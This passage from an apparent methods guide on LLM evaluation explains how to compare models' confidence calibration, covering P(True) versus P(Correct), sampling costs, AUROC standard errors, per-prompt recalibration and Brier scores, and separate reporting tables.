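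If P(Correct) is 0.20 higher than P(True) on average in this subset, the proprietary model's mean P(True) over all the questions is about 0.92 − 0.20, or 0.72. The open model's is 0.68, so about 0.04 of the original 0.24 gap remains when both models are compared on P(True).

At the example prices from the previous section, ten verdicts on each of the 200 existing answers would cost $1.64, or about $22 with 500 reasoning tokens per call. The full sampling procedure would cost about $18, or about $238 with the reasoning tokens, and would bring back the mismatch between questions and answers.

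A subset of this size is less useful for comparing AUROCs. With 140 right answers, 60 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.035, so a difference of 0.05 between two models could easily be due to chance. Ties between repeated verdicts would also tend to lower the proprietary model's AUROC.

Another remedy is to recalibrate the scores with a separate adjustment for each model and measure, using graded answers to questions that are left out of the comparison. This makes thresholds more comparable, because an adjusted score of 0.8 should mean about an 80% chance of being right for either model. But the adjusted scores can't show which model was overconfident to begin with. In the invented case, both means would move to about 0.70.

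Recalibration also does not remove differences in ranking. After Kim and Kang recalibrated the token scores separately for each prompt, the Brier score was still 0.196 for the first plain prompt and 0.170 for the original one. Applying an adjustment fitted on one prompt to scores from the other made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations, by an average of 0.124 in one direction and 0.149 in the other. Researchers therefore have to refit the adjustment whenever the prompt changes.

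A study that lacks the resources for any of this can report P(True) and P(Correct) in separate tables and compare models only within each table. This takes no extra calls, but the study then can't rank open models against proprietary ones by confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that people who use a model rely on its stated confidence, while token probabilities matter more for analysing models and for software that decides when to withhold an answer. A reader choosing a chatbot may therefore need only the table of stated confidence.
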